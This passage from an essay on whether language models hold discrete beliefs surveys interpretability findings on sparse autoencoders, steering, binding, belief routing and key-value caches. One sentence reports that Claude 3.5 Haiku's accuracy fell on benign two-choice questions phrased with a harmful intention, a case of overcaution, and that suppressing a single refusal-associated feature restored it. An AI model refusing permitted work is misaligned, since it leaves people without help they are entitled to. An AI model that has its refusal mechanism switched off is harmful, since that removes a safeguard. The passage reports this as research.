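| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the reading is perfect. With two, it shows the right features at half strength. A cleverer method could recover their full strength if it could assume that no more than two features are ever active, because no other combination of one or two features gives the same pattern. With all three active, the arrows cancel out and the pattern is the same as when nothing is active, so no method could tell the two cases apart.

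The effect of removing a feature also depends on which other features are active. If the first two are active and we subtract the second arrow, the reading for the first rises from 0.5 to 1. If all three are active and we subtract the third arrow, the readings for the other two rise from 0 to 0.5.

Only the active features in an activation pattern interfere with one another, so a layer can represent far more features than it has units and still keep them distinct, as long as few are active at once. In a linear associative memory, where facts share the same weights, every stored fact whose cue overlaps with the incoming one adds to the crosstalk, even if it is irrelevant to the question. This difference is the best reason to expect occurrent thoughts to be more discrete than standing beliefs.

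How many features can be active at once depends on how the network reads them. According to Shi and colleagues, a method that uses only dot products needs a layer whose width grows almost as the square of the number of active features, while a method that searches for the smallest set of features that would explain the pattern needs a width roughly proportional to that number. Ten times as many active features would require about a hundred times the width with the first method and ten times with the second. The next layer of a network takes dot products and applies a simple nonlinear function, so it can't do the second method's search in one step.

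### Sparse autoencoders

We chose the three arrows ourselves, but nobody knows in advance which directions a trained network uses. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that estimates them. It learns to reproduce an activation pattern x by way of a much wider layer in which few units are active:

aᵢ = f(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here aᵢ is the activity of feature i, eᵢ and cᵢ determine when it becomes active, f turns negative totals into zero, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The constant list b is the same for every pattern. Training minimises

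|x − x̂|² + λ(a₁|d₁| + a₂|d₂| + a₃|d₃| + …)

The first term penalises errors in the copy x̂, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. The autoencoder therefore learns to reconstruct each pattern from a few of its many features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested whether this would work on a large commercial model. They used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, and trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Chalmers puts the layer's width at somewhat over 10,000 dimensions, so the features far outnumbered the dimensions, but their directions stay readable when so few are active together. However, the training penalised activity, so the small number of active features is partly a result of the method.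 The autoencoders' reconstructions also captured only about two thirds of the variation in the activations.

One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. To test whether features affect what the model does, Templeton and colleagues held them at artificial levels, which researchers call *steering*. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in computer code. Raising it made the model produce an error message for correct code, and pushing it below zero made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. A third feature responded to functions that add numbers. When the researchers raised it as the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model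 answered 3.

The addition example is the most convincing, because it changed one step of a calculation in a predictable way. But these are selected cases, and some of the changes were far larger than any that occur naturally. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues that scored steering from 0 to 2. The score reflected whether the intended concept appeared and whether the model still wrote fluently and followed instructions. Steering with autoencoder features scored 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. The features scored low partly because their labels were poor. In 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen chose the features more carefully and got results close to those of fine-tuning.

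A single feature can still have a large effect. In a November 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48% when the questions included a harmful intention. Suppressing one feature associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers did not check broadly for other changes, so the result shows that the feature affects accuracy but not that one can remove it without changing anything else.

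### Whether the features belong to the network

If occurrent thoughts are made of features, it matters whether the features an autoencoder finds are parts of the network or products of the method. One reason to doubt that they are parts of the network is *splitting*, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Shi and colleagues report a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data that had exactly two features. An autoencoder with 1,000 features scored better on the training objective than the best one with two. So a finer division does not necessarily reveal anything about the network.

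*Absorption* hides features that are present. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" by orthogonal arrows of length 1, and every text about a dog activates both. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ on such texts. If its "dog" feature instead points along the sum of the two arrows, that feature alone can reproduce the pattern just as well, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. The "animal" feature is then inactive whenever the animal is a dog. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a real case in the language model Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for words that begin with S was inactive for "short", and a feature specific to "short" represented the initial S instead.

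Absorption would be a problem for what Chalmers calls *thought logging*, a running record of a system's propositional attitudes, because the log would omit "animal" even though the pattern still represented it. It is less of a problem for the question of discreteness, because the thought that there is a dog in the garden already implies that there is an animal there.

The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder and on the random numbers it starts from. Leask and colleagues (2025) took the 49,152 directions that one autoencoder had found in GPT-2 and trained a second autoencoder on them. The second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four simpler ones, so many of the supposed units may be compounds, though it captured only 55% of the variation. But when two smaller autoencoders started from different random numbers, 94% of the features in one had a close match in the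 other. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that fail to recur contribute little to the network's predictions and tend to lie in groups of dimensions that do recur. Different runs may therefore find the same information but divide it into different features.

Bushnaq and colleagues had more success dividing the weights of a small model into parts. The number of parts in use levelled off as they allowed more. This is some evidence against the view that activations divide more cleanly than weights.

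Some contents don't correspond to single directions. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months as points on circles. In two of the models, copying only the circular part of a layer from one run to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) showed that autoencoders cover such curves with many overlapping features. Features for years, for example, might respond to a decade or to a final digit. The thought that it is Tuesday might then be a position on a circle that no single feature captures. It could still be separable, because the position could change while the rest of the pattern stayed the same.

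These findings mostly count against autoencoders, not against discrete thoughts. Absorption, for example, can occur even when the network's own features are orthogonal. But the findings do mean that we can't tell how many thoughts a model is having by counting the features an autoencoder lists.

### From features to propositions

To represent a proposition, a network has to bind the right parts together, so even a perfect list of its active features would not be a list of its thoughts. Chalmers points out that if a system's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Likewise, "Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in Peru" involves the same names and countries as "Greg lives in Peru and Ana lives in Italy".

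Feng and Steinhardt found that language models do this with a kind of tag. When a model reads "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", the lists for "cup" and "blue" share a component that marks them as a pair, and the lists for "bowl" and "green" share a different one. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes a related experiment in which Dai and colleagues changed the component that marks an entity's place in the order, which made the model pair the entity with a different attribute. One can therefore change which proposition a model represents without changing the concepts in it.

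Feng and colleagues (2024) used the tags to read whole propositions from a model's activations. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and a third identifies which name and country match. Together they can recover, for example, the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers regards this as a promising step but notes that the researchers have to choose the categories in advance.

In these experiments, the parts of a proposition are at different tokens, so no single activation pattern need contain all of it. The model doesn't always combine the parts later, either. Steele and colleagues gave two models a description of a cup and a bowl, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. When the text mentioned the cup again, a probe could identify the cup's colours only 7 to 9 percentage points better than the bowl's. After about 16 sentences of filler, this advantage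 had almost disappeared. They conclude that a model retrieves the pairing of object and colours from the earlier text when a question requires it and does not keep it ready in a fixed place.

### How models keep belief and reality apart

A thought also involves an attitude. One can believe that the cup is blue, suppose it for the sake of argument, or note that somebody else believes it. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) examined how models represent somebody else's belief. Their texts had the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models had to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" and "In fact the cup is". The researchers varied the order of the two statements, so a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour it had read.

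The researchers searched for a small group of directions along which activity copied from another text would change the model's answer. They found one for the colour, which they call the *value slot*. They identified it using only questions about what Anna thinks, but it controlled answers about reality 87–95% as well as it controlled answers about her thoughts. So this part of the pattern represents the colour without marking it as believed or real.

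Whether the model answered with the belief or the reality depended on a different group of directions, the *router*, at the last token of the question. After the text about Anna, the model usually completes "The cup is" with "red". The researchers copied the router's activity into this text from another about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. The model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, every time, and never gave the colour from the other text. A separate router switched answers from belief to reality, and neither was very effective at making the opposite switch.

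The copying might have created a mechanism that the models don't normally use, so the researchers also removed the routers from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on what Anna thinks from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy on the facts from 100% to 2%. Removing the wrong router or an equally large random group of directions made little difference.

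A model can also infer Anna's belief from what she has seen. If she saw Ben paint the cup blue but didn't see someone repaint it red, the model outputs "blue" when asked what colour she thinks it is. The inferred colour largely shares a value slot with colours stated in the text. When the researchers changed which painter a character had seen, the answer changed in about 99% of cases.

Within a thought about Anna, content and attitude are functionally distinct, because one can change the colour or the perspective without changing the other. But the belief is Anna's, and "reality" is whatever the text presents as real, so the experiment does not show what distinguishes the model's own beliefs from its suppositions. The companion paper suggests that this difference may be smaller than one would expect. A group of directions that controls answers about hypothetical situations also largely controls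 answers about beliefs, paintings and the past, and the models separate belief from hypothesis no more sharply than they separate it from paintings or the past.

### Adding, replacing and using an active thought

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran experiments on Claude models that are similar to the tests for standing beliefs. For each word in the vocabulary, they computed a direction that makes the model more likely, on average across many texts, to produce that word now or later. About 25 of these directions were typically active at once in the middle layers. After reading only "shark", the model also had the directions for "whale", "fish" and "ocean" active, so the number of active directions isn't a count of thoughts.

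To add a content, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and they activated the direction for a word such as "lightning" while it read the message. In most trials, the model named the planted word when it described what it had noticed. In the lightning example, it did not produce the word before then. An added content can therefore have little visible effect until the task requires it.

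A model can also keep a content active while doing something unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When the model was halfway through writing "crookedly", the direction for "orange" was active across a range of layers. The last few layers represented the rest of the word, which the model then wrote.

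Replacing one content with another gave more mixed results. The researchers made the same swap in prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, exchanging the direction for "France" with the one for "China", and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when made at double strength. They failed most often when the original direction was only weakly active, so in those cases the model may have represented the content in some other way.

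When one content is active, competing contents also tend not to be. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model an artificial word, a mixture of two country names. In the early layers, the activation pattern lay between the patterns for the two countries. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to one or the other. This would help keep contents distinct even when their directions overlap.

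A content can nevertheless be active without affecting what the model does, so finding it active is not enough to show that the model is using it. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the swap did not change the language in which the model continued the passage, which was still Spanish, although the direction for "Spanish" had been active in all of these tasks.

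In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues separated two uses of the same content. Their text stated an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. In a model with 3 billion parameters, intervening on some directions always changed the colour the model reported but never the person it chose. Intervening on other directions always changed the person and changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in a second model. We would normally expect someone who thinks a cup is blue to call it blue and to sort it with the blue things. After the first kind of intervention, the model has only one of these dispositions.

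Active contents do better on the tests of adding and removing than the stored facts in the editing experiments, at least in simple cases. But the tests are easier for active contents, because a change to activations lasts for only one run and researchers seldom check everything else it alters during that run.

The remaining test is whether we can identify which thought led Clouseau to his conclusion. If he thinks of the train and not the hotel while he reasons, his activations could show that only one of the two thoughts was available to him. But if both are active, neither may have played a part, as the Spanish passage shows. And if either thought would have been enough for the conclusion, Stich's objection to Clark's test also applies to occurrent thoughts, unless we can trace each thought's effects through the reasoning.

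## Cached context states in transformers

Besides its weights and its passing activations, a transformer has a third store, the *key-value cache*. As it processes a text, it keeps some of the activations it computes for each token and uses them again whenever it processes a later one. Like other activations, the cached values are computed from the text rather than learned in training, but they can last much longer.

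### How the cache works

An attention head multiplies each token's list of activations, x, by three weight matrices. The results are a query, a key and a value:

q = W_q x, k = W_k x, v = W_v x

The head compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, including its own. It turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average the values. If K and V are tables with one row for each token's key and value, and d is the length of a key, the output is

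softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. A token whose key matches the query well therefore gets a large share, and the others get small ones.

Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so a token's keys and values never change once the model has computed them. The model stores them in a cache and discards the query, which no other token needs. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) divides inference into two phases. In *prefill*, the model fills the cache by processing the prompt. In *decoding*, it writes its response one token at a time and adds each new token's keys and values to the cache.

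The cache can be large. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, so the cache stores 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, that is 128 KiB per token, or 16 GiB for a text of 131,072 tokens, which is about as much memory as the model's weights take up.

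### The 1990 objections

Ramsey and colleagues denied that beliefs could be activation patterns because patterns disappear when the input changes and because a network has at most one at a time. Neither objection applies to the cache, since its entries stay in place while the model reads on and there are thousands of them at once. In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) saved the caches of documents to disk and reloaded them when a later request used the same document.

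Most entries are also idle or nearly idle at any given step, as most of a person's beliefs are. In an ordinary attention head, softmax gives every entry a share of attention above zero, but some recent models skip most entries. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes attention layers that score blocks of earlier tokens and read only the highest-scoring ones. In such a layer, an entry outside those blocks has no effect on the current token, but a later token may still read it.

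So if its contents are separate, the cache is both lasting and discrete, as nothing in Network A was.

### Traces of deleted text

Each cache entry has its own place in memory, like a file on a disk, and deleting one is simple. *PeekKV* (2026) shows that removing a token with attention share a leaves the other keys and values unchanged and divides each remaining share by 1 − a. If three tokens have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first leaves the others with 0.6 and 0.4.

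The information in cached keys and values is not easy to separate by token. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. In higher layers, they are computed from a list of numbers to which attention has already added information about earlier tokens. If we delete the entries for "Michael", the entries for "Jordan" may still carry the information that the name refers to the basketball player.

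Ikeda and colleagues gave a model with more than 100 billion parameters a sentence stating the user's surname, followed by a document, and saved only the document's part of the cache. They then loaded it into a new conversation and asked for the name. The model gave the right surname in at least one of three attempts for 35 of 100 names. It never gave the right surname when no name had come before the document. The original prompt also asked the model to recall the name, which may have made such leaks more likely. But the saved numbers carried information that was nowhere in the document's text, so we can't treat a cache as just a copy of the text.

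Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, measured how much information later cache entries retain. In one of their 600 test cases, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator, which changes the creator's employer from Dark Horse Comics to Pixar.

With the whole cache available, the largest of three models correctly answered 97% of questions about the outdated records. When the researchers hid the cache entries for those records, it still answered 82% correctly. When they also recomputed the later entries with those records out of view, its score fell to 45%. Moving the existing entries together to close the gap had almost no effect. In the other two models, recomputing lowered the scores by 41 and 20 percentage points. Much of the information about the outdated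 records had therefore survived in the entries for later text. It also interfered with answers to current questions, since recomputing raised the largest model's score on those from 84% to 96%.

### Conclusions stored in advance

Later entries can also contain conclusions that the model has drawn from earlier ones. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models an order's status and a rule that an order may be cancelled only if its status is "pending". Li then changed the status from "pending" to "shipped" and recomputed only the entries for that field. Llama-3.1-8B still acted as though the order were pending. It changed its decision only when Li also recomputed the entries after the field.

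According to Li, the model computes its decision while processing the prompt and stores it in the entries for later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. To test this, Li left the status alone and changed one word in the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Copying the later entries from this run into the original run reversed the model's decision, while copying only the entries for the changed word had no effect. So the later entries held a conclusion, not just another copy of the status.

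A transformer may reach a conclusion at an earlier step and only report it when it answers, like Clouseau in Stich's case. The attention shares at the answer may then be highest for a line break rather than for the fact the model used. To find out which fact that was, we would have to look at the earlier step, where the model reached the conclusion.

Li puts the direct contribution of the field's own entries at less than 1% of the decision, but this doesn't hold for every model. Recomputing those entries alone produced about 14% of the full change in Mistral-7B, and 55% in Llama-3.1-70B in a test where the field was part of a longer record about a user. When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step before deciding, changing the field alone was enough to change the decision, apparently because the model consulted the field again. The same change had no effect without the reasoning. Whether we can change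 one content therefore depends on how the model uses the cache as well as on what the cache contains.

Such traces need not count against separate beliefs, because people often forget their evidence and keep the conclusion. If Clouseau forgot that the train was out of service but still thought the butler was lying, we would not conclude that he never had a separate belief about the train. The surviving surnames are a more serious problem, because in that case the deleted content itself remained.

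### Erasing and transplanting entries

Recomputing every later entry removes the traces, but it takes a long time for long texts. To avoid this, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, trained a small addition to a model that replaces the entries for an unwanted passage with new ones, calculated to make the model respond as if the passage had never been there. They tested it on 822 questions about long documents containing a misleading passage. Deleting the passage's entries left 329 wrong answers, telling the model to ignore the passage left 625, and the trained replacement left 94. Full recomputation left even fewer.

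The replacement counteracts the traces in later entries but doesn't remove them, and in about half of the 94 failures the model still answered from the misleading passage. This is a little like teaching someone to discount a rumour she still remembers. A dispositionalist might accept that she no longer believes the rumour, but the information is still stored.

Cached entries can also work in contexts other than the one that produced them. Li computed the entries for a set of instructions in isolation, adjusted the keys for their new positions, and inserted the entries into other prompts. In twelve models, the next-token scores closely matched those from processing the whole prompt from scratch, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.999.

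Such transplants work less well when facts depend on each other. In one test, one line specified which setting mattered and another gave that setting's value. The model's decisions matched those from full processing 76% of the time when Li computed the two lines in the same block, but only 46% of the time when the lines were in separate blocks. Separating two unrelated facts lowered agreement by only 4 percentage points. Ikeda and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they reused whole documents. Scores on questions about a single document stayed at 0.42, but scores on one test that required combining several documents fell from 0.80 to 0.50.

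A model can avoid these traces by encoding each block of text without access to the others, as in Wang and Liu (2026)'s *Memory as a Cache*. A second part of the model then reads from all the encoded blocks. Deleting a block leaves exactly the memory that would have existed if the model had never read it. In models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, prediction error ranged from 4.7% lower to 2.8% higher than in a transformer of the same size that encoded positions in the same way. Transformers with the rotary position encoding that is now common did 7.4–8.5% better than the new design. A cache therefore does not have to mix its contents as a transformer's does, but the mixing may help transformers relate one part of a text to another.

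### Linear attention and the delta rule

Some models have no separate entries to delete. If we leave out the softmax and the scaling, an attention head's output is the sum of v_j(k_j·q) over all the tokens so far. We can add up the tables v_jk_jᵀ first and multiply by the query afterwards. The head then needs only one matrix, which it updates at each token:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_tk_tᵀ

Its output is S_tq_t. This mechanism is called *linear attention*, and the matrix is a linear associative memory like the one that stored the capitals of France and Japan. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, call such matrices *fast weights* because they work like weights but change with every token. They also point out that the matrix has limited capacity, as any such memory does, while an ordinary cache keeps growing.

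Simple addition also handles changes badly. Suppose a text describes a blue cup and a green bowl. The cup has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 1) for blue, and the bowl has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 2) for green. The matrix is [[3, 0], [1, 2]]. If someone then paints the cup red, which has the value (1, 3), addition gives [[4, 0], [4, 2]]. The cup's key now returns (4, 4), the sum of the values for blue and red.

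The *delta rule* looks up what the matrix already returns for a key and writes only the difference:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t(v_t − S_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀ

where β_t, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to write. With β_t = 1, the difference between red and blue is (−2, 2), and the matrix becomes [[1, 0], [3, 2]]. The cup's key returns red and the bowl's key still returns green. But if the bowl's key were (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the cup's, repainting the cup would shift the bowl's answer by (−1.2, 1.2).

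*FG²-GDN* (2026) explains that this update is a step of gradient descent. The same kind of step caused a memory to mix up Paris and Tokyo when it was trained on Japan's capital, but here the step happens while the model processes text. Activations can therefore have the same problem with shared storage as trained weights.

*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) combines the delta rule with a gate. The gate first multiplies the whole matrix by a number between 0 and 1, so everything in it fades together, and the delta rule then changes one association. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) controls erasing and writing separately.

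Because a matrix of fixed size can't preserve every detail exactly, many designers now build hybrids. The Qwen Team's model has three layers with such a matrix for every layer of ordinary attention, so it stores the same text as separate entries in some layers and as a superposed sum in others. *TokenGate* (2026) discards unimportant tokens from the cache of a hybrid model, but it can't remove individual tokens from the fixed-size matrices, which still reflect the tokens already processed.

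### Moving context into weights

Engineers can also fill a cache by training. Eyuboglu and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the keys and values of a small cache until the model responds as it would with a whole collection of documents in its context. They call the trained cache a cartridge. On long-document tests, cartridges matched the performance of the full cache while using 38.6 times less memory.

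When the cartridge was trained only to predict the documents' next tokens, the model could reproduce the text perfectly but answered other kinds of questions poorly. Training the cartridge on invented conversations about the documents made the information usable for more purposes. That wider use is closer to what we expect of a belief than the ability to recite a sentence is.

Each entry in an ordinary cache belongs to a token. A cartridge's entries have separate addresses but no assigned tokens, so there is no obvious entry to delete to remove a single fact. Whole cartridges are easier to separate. Eyuboglu and colleagues could join independently trained cartridges and ask questions about both sets of documents. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large collections, and *Cartridges++* (2026) tries to stop a cartridge from disrupting answers to unrelated questions.

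Other methods move a context into the weights. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, that turns a document into a low-rank change to a language model's weights in a single pass. The changed model is meant to answer questions as the original would with the document in its context. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the changes for all the layers together. According to *Internalizer* (2026), earlier hypernetworks each worked with only one base model, and none had generated weight changes for a model with more than about 14 billion parameters.

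Subtracting the weight change removes the document as a whole but does not separate the facts within it. A change to the weights also affects every conversation that uses them. In Li's comparison, editing the weights to record that one order had shipped made the model treat all the pending orders as shipped and changed half of a set of unrelated decisions. Correcting the status with an extra line in one conversation's cache had neither effect.

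### Whether a cached state is a belief

If these conversions work well, a model could store a document's contents first in its cache and then in its weights, and give much the same answers. It would be odd to say that the model came to believe the contents only when they moved to the weights. We therefore have to judge whether the information is a standing belief by how long it lasts, how the model reuses it and what effect it has, rather than by where it is stored.

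A cached state can last for seconds or, on a disk, for years. A short duration doesn't rule it out as a standing belief, since Henry may believe for only an hour that his keys are in the refrigerator. The same entries can help answer many different questions, including ones that nobody had thought of when the model read the text. This makes cached states more like standing beliefs than prolonged occurrent thoughts. On Bartlett's account, an occurrent state is active, and most cached entries do little or nothing at any particular step.

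A model that reads a novel, a lie or a report of Anna's mistaken opinion keeps cached entries for all three, just as Network A produces a pattern for "Fish have legs". An entry counts towards a belief only if the model relies on its content as true. Models sometimes rely on what they read in this way, but Slocum and colleagues found that they often gave up facts from a prompt when challenged.

Context can also influence a model's opinions more broadly. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's stance shifts as conversations and reading build up. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that this happened without any change to the model's parameters, so a model's opinion at a given moment can depend on its cache as well as its weights. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large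 Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines beliefs as internal representations that emerge in response to an input. This definition suits occurrent beliefs, but it leaves out whatever a model believes before it receives any input.

The answer also depends on what counts as the believer. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, each with its own cache. An order may be pending in one conversation while the same order has shipped in another. If the believer is the weights alone, it is hard to attribute either belief to it. If the believer is the model together with one cache, it has a consistent view of the order within each conversation. The second interpretation fits the model's behaviour better. It implies that the cached states a model relies on as true are standing beliefs, though they may last only as long as the conversation.

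## Whether stored beliefs act only by becoming occurrent

Standing beliefs seem able to go unused for a long time, as a cached fact can go unused for hundreds of steps before it is needed. Clouseau may have known for weeks that the hotel was closed before the fact mattered to anything he did. If standing beliefs do nothing until something activates them, there is a simple answer to the dilemma of 1990, which was that nothing in Network A both lasts and acts separately. On a *two-level* view, no single state has to do both. Standing beliefs last and can share all their weights. They affect reasoning only by producing occurrent thoughts, so only the thoughts need to be separate causes.

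### Two kinds of state for two jobs

Goldman argued in 1970 that standing wants and beliefs cause actions only by becoming active. Ramsey and colleagues describe beliefs in much the same way. In Alice's case, for example, the desire that played no part in her trip to the office might have become active if she had lacked the other desire. Folk psychology, as they present it, therefore already includes lasting states that are active only some of the time.

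They also assume that the lasting state and the active state are the same thing, which is true of semantic networks but not of neural networks.

Egan argues that symbolic models don't give a single account of standing and occurrent belief either. Some of their supporters use symbols only for "core" cases, which take part in actual thinking, and treat standing beliefs as dispositions. Egan objects that they haven't explained how a standing belief could then come to play a role in thinking.

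Neural networks fit Goldman's claim better, at least in simple cases. The claim is literally true of a linear associative memory, where a stored fact has an effect only if something like its cue is present, and that effect is to add its answer to the network's activations.

### Clouseau's inference at two levels

On a first attempt at a two-level analysis, Clouseau's belief about the hotel played a part in his inference if and only if it produced a thought about the hotel while he was reasoning. If he thought only of the train, his belief about the hotel played no part, even if the same weights store his beliefs about both.

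This answers one complaint that Ramsey and colleagues made about dispositions, which was that they could not see how a network's disposition to respond to one proposition might contribute to its response to another. The disposition can contribute if the network produces the pattern for the first proposition while answering a question about the second. Network A never does this, but a network that reasons in several steps can.

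The analysis also deals with the backup causes in Stich's objection to Clark, because only thoughts Clouseau actually had count, not thoughts he would have had. If he reached his conclusion last week and is only repeating it today, the relevant thoughts are last week's.

However, the "if" part of the analysis fails. Clouseau might think of the closed hotel during his inference only because he had hoped to stay there. Language models can also have active contents that don't affect a given result, like the "Spanish" direction that did not affect the language in which a model continued a passage. So for Clouseau's belief about the hotel to act in his inference, the thought must also help produce the conclusion.

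Palermos (2018), in *Epistemic presentism*, doubts that a reason can be idle in this way. In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a racist believes that the members of another race are especially prone to a disease. He later becomes a doctor and finds good scientific evidence for this, but according to Lehrer he still believes it only out of prejudice. Palermos finds this hard to imagine. He thinks someone who believes both reasons at the same time will base the conclusion on both, and that the doctor could rely on prejudice alone only if the evidence were not active in his mind.

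If Palermos is right, we only need to find out which thoughts about the butler's story Clouseau had in mind. But the doctor could surely think of the evidence before connecting it to his old opinion. A person can have two premises in mind and fail to see what follows from one of them. To find out which thought Clouseau used, we would have to trace its effects.

### Stored information that never becomes a thought

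A more serious objection concerns the "only if" part. Weights determine how a network moves from one activation pattern to the next, so stored information might guide an inference without any pattern representing it.

O’Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, set out the difference between networks and conventional computers with the help of distinctions from Daniel Dennett. Their example of a conventional computer is a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine can hold information in three ways that matter here:

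- *Explicit* information is written on the tape.
- *Potentially explicit* information is not on the tape, but the machine can work it out and write it down.
- *Tacit* information is built into how the head operates, and nothing need ever write it down.

In a Turing machine, potentially explicit information has no effect until the machine writes it on the tape. A machine that could work out that the hotel is closed, but has not done so, behaves as if it lacked that information. Tacit information, by contrast, affects every step.

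O'Brien and Opie classify the information in a network's stable activation patterns as explicit. They classify the information stored in its weights as potentially explicit, because the right input will produce the corresponding pattern, but also as tacit, because the weights determine how the network processes every input. They conclude that in "a real sense" everything stored in a network is causally active whenever it responds to an input.

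O'Brien and Opie's conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that all the weights are in use. If every stored fact helped to cause every response, the hotel belief would play a part in all of Clouseau's inferences, even those about the weather. But in the memory for capitals, Japan's table contributed nothing to recalling Paris. When cues overlap, the other facts contribute crosstalk, which is an error in recall, not an inference from those facts.

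A weaker version of the objection still holds, because some stored information must be able to guide thinking without becoming explicit. O'Brien and Opie take the argument for this from Dennett, who credits it to Ryle. Suppose a thinker could follow a rule only by first representing it. She would then need to know how to apply the represented rule, which would require representing a second rule, and so on without end. At some point she must be able to take a step without first representing a rule for it.

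Clouseau takes one such step when he infers from the hotel being closed that the butler did not sleep there. He presumably believes that closed hotels take no guests, but he need not have thought of it. His learned tendency to move from one thought to the next may have been enough. Network A is a simpler example. If it learned the rule about which kinds of properties go with which animals, the rule guides all of its answers, but none of its activation patterns represents the rule.

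In a 1967 experiment by Arthur Reber, people memorised strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar and then judged whether new strings were grammatical. They did better than chance but could not state the rules. Many psychologists concluded that the participants had learned the rules unconsciously.

O'Brien and Opie prefer another explanation. When Dulany and colleagues repeated the task in 1984, they asked participants to mark the features of each string that had led to their judgement. The marked features amounted to simple rules of limited accuracy, which together predicted the judgements, including the mistakes. Other studies found that people remembered particular pairs and triples of letters and looked for them in the new strings. So the participants may have relied on thoughts about fragments, without being guided by a representation of the whole grammar. This fits the two-level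 view, though someone who judged a string by an unconscious rule might also mark whatever features seemed to fit her judgement.

Whether the surviving objection matters depends on which tacit information counts as belief. We wouldn't normally describe someone's sense of which letter strings look right as beliefs about a grammar. Clouseau's grasp of how hotels work is a harder case, because he would readily state it if asked and could use it to plan a holiday. It seems natural to say he concluded the butler was lying partly because he knew closed hotels take no guests. A defender of the two-level view can reply that this knowledge is part of how he moves from premises to conclusion and is not a further premise. But the defender then has to give up the claim that *every* standing belief acts by becoming a thought, and restrict it to beliefs that serve as premises, including those about the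 hotel and the train. The claim would no longer cover background beliefs that only shape the steps of the inference.

### Active without being conscious

The two-level view requires the hotel belief to become active, but not necessarily conscious. Like Bartlett, Palermos allows occurrent beliefs to be unconscious. His example, from David Armstrong, is a driver who "comes to" after a long stretch on automatic pilot, during which he stopped at every red light.

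O'Brien and Opie can't accept this description, because they identify conscious experience with stable patterns of activation in the brain. On their theory, every explicit representation is conscious, and anything unconscious affects thinking through the connection weights and the activity that precedes a stable pattern. They would have to say either that the driver consciously saw each light and immediately forgot it, or that he braked in response to the light without his brain forming a stable pattern for it.

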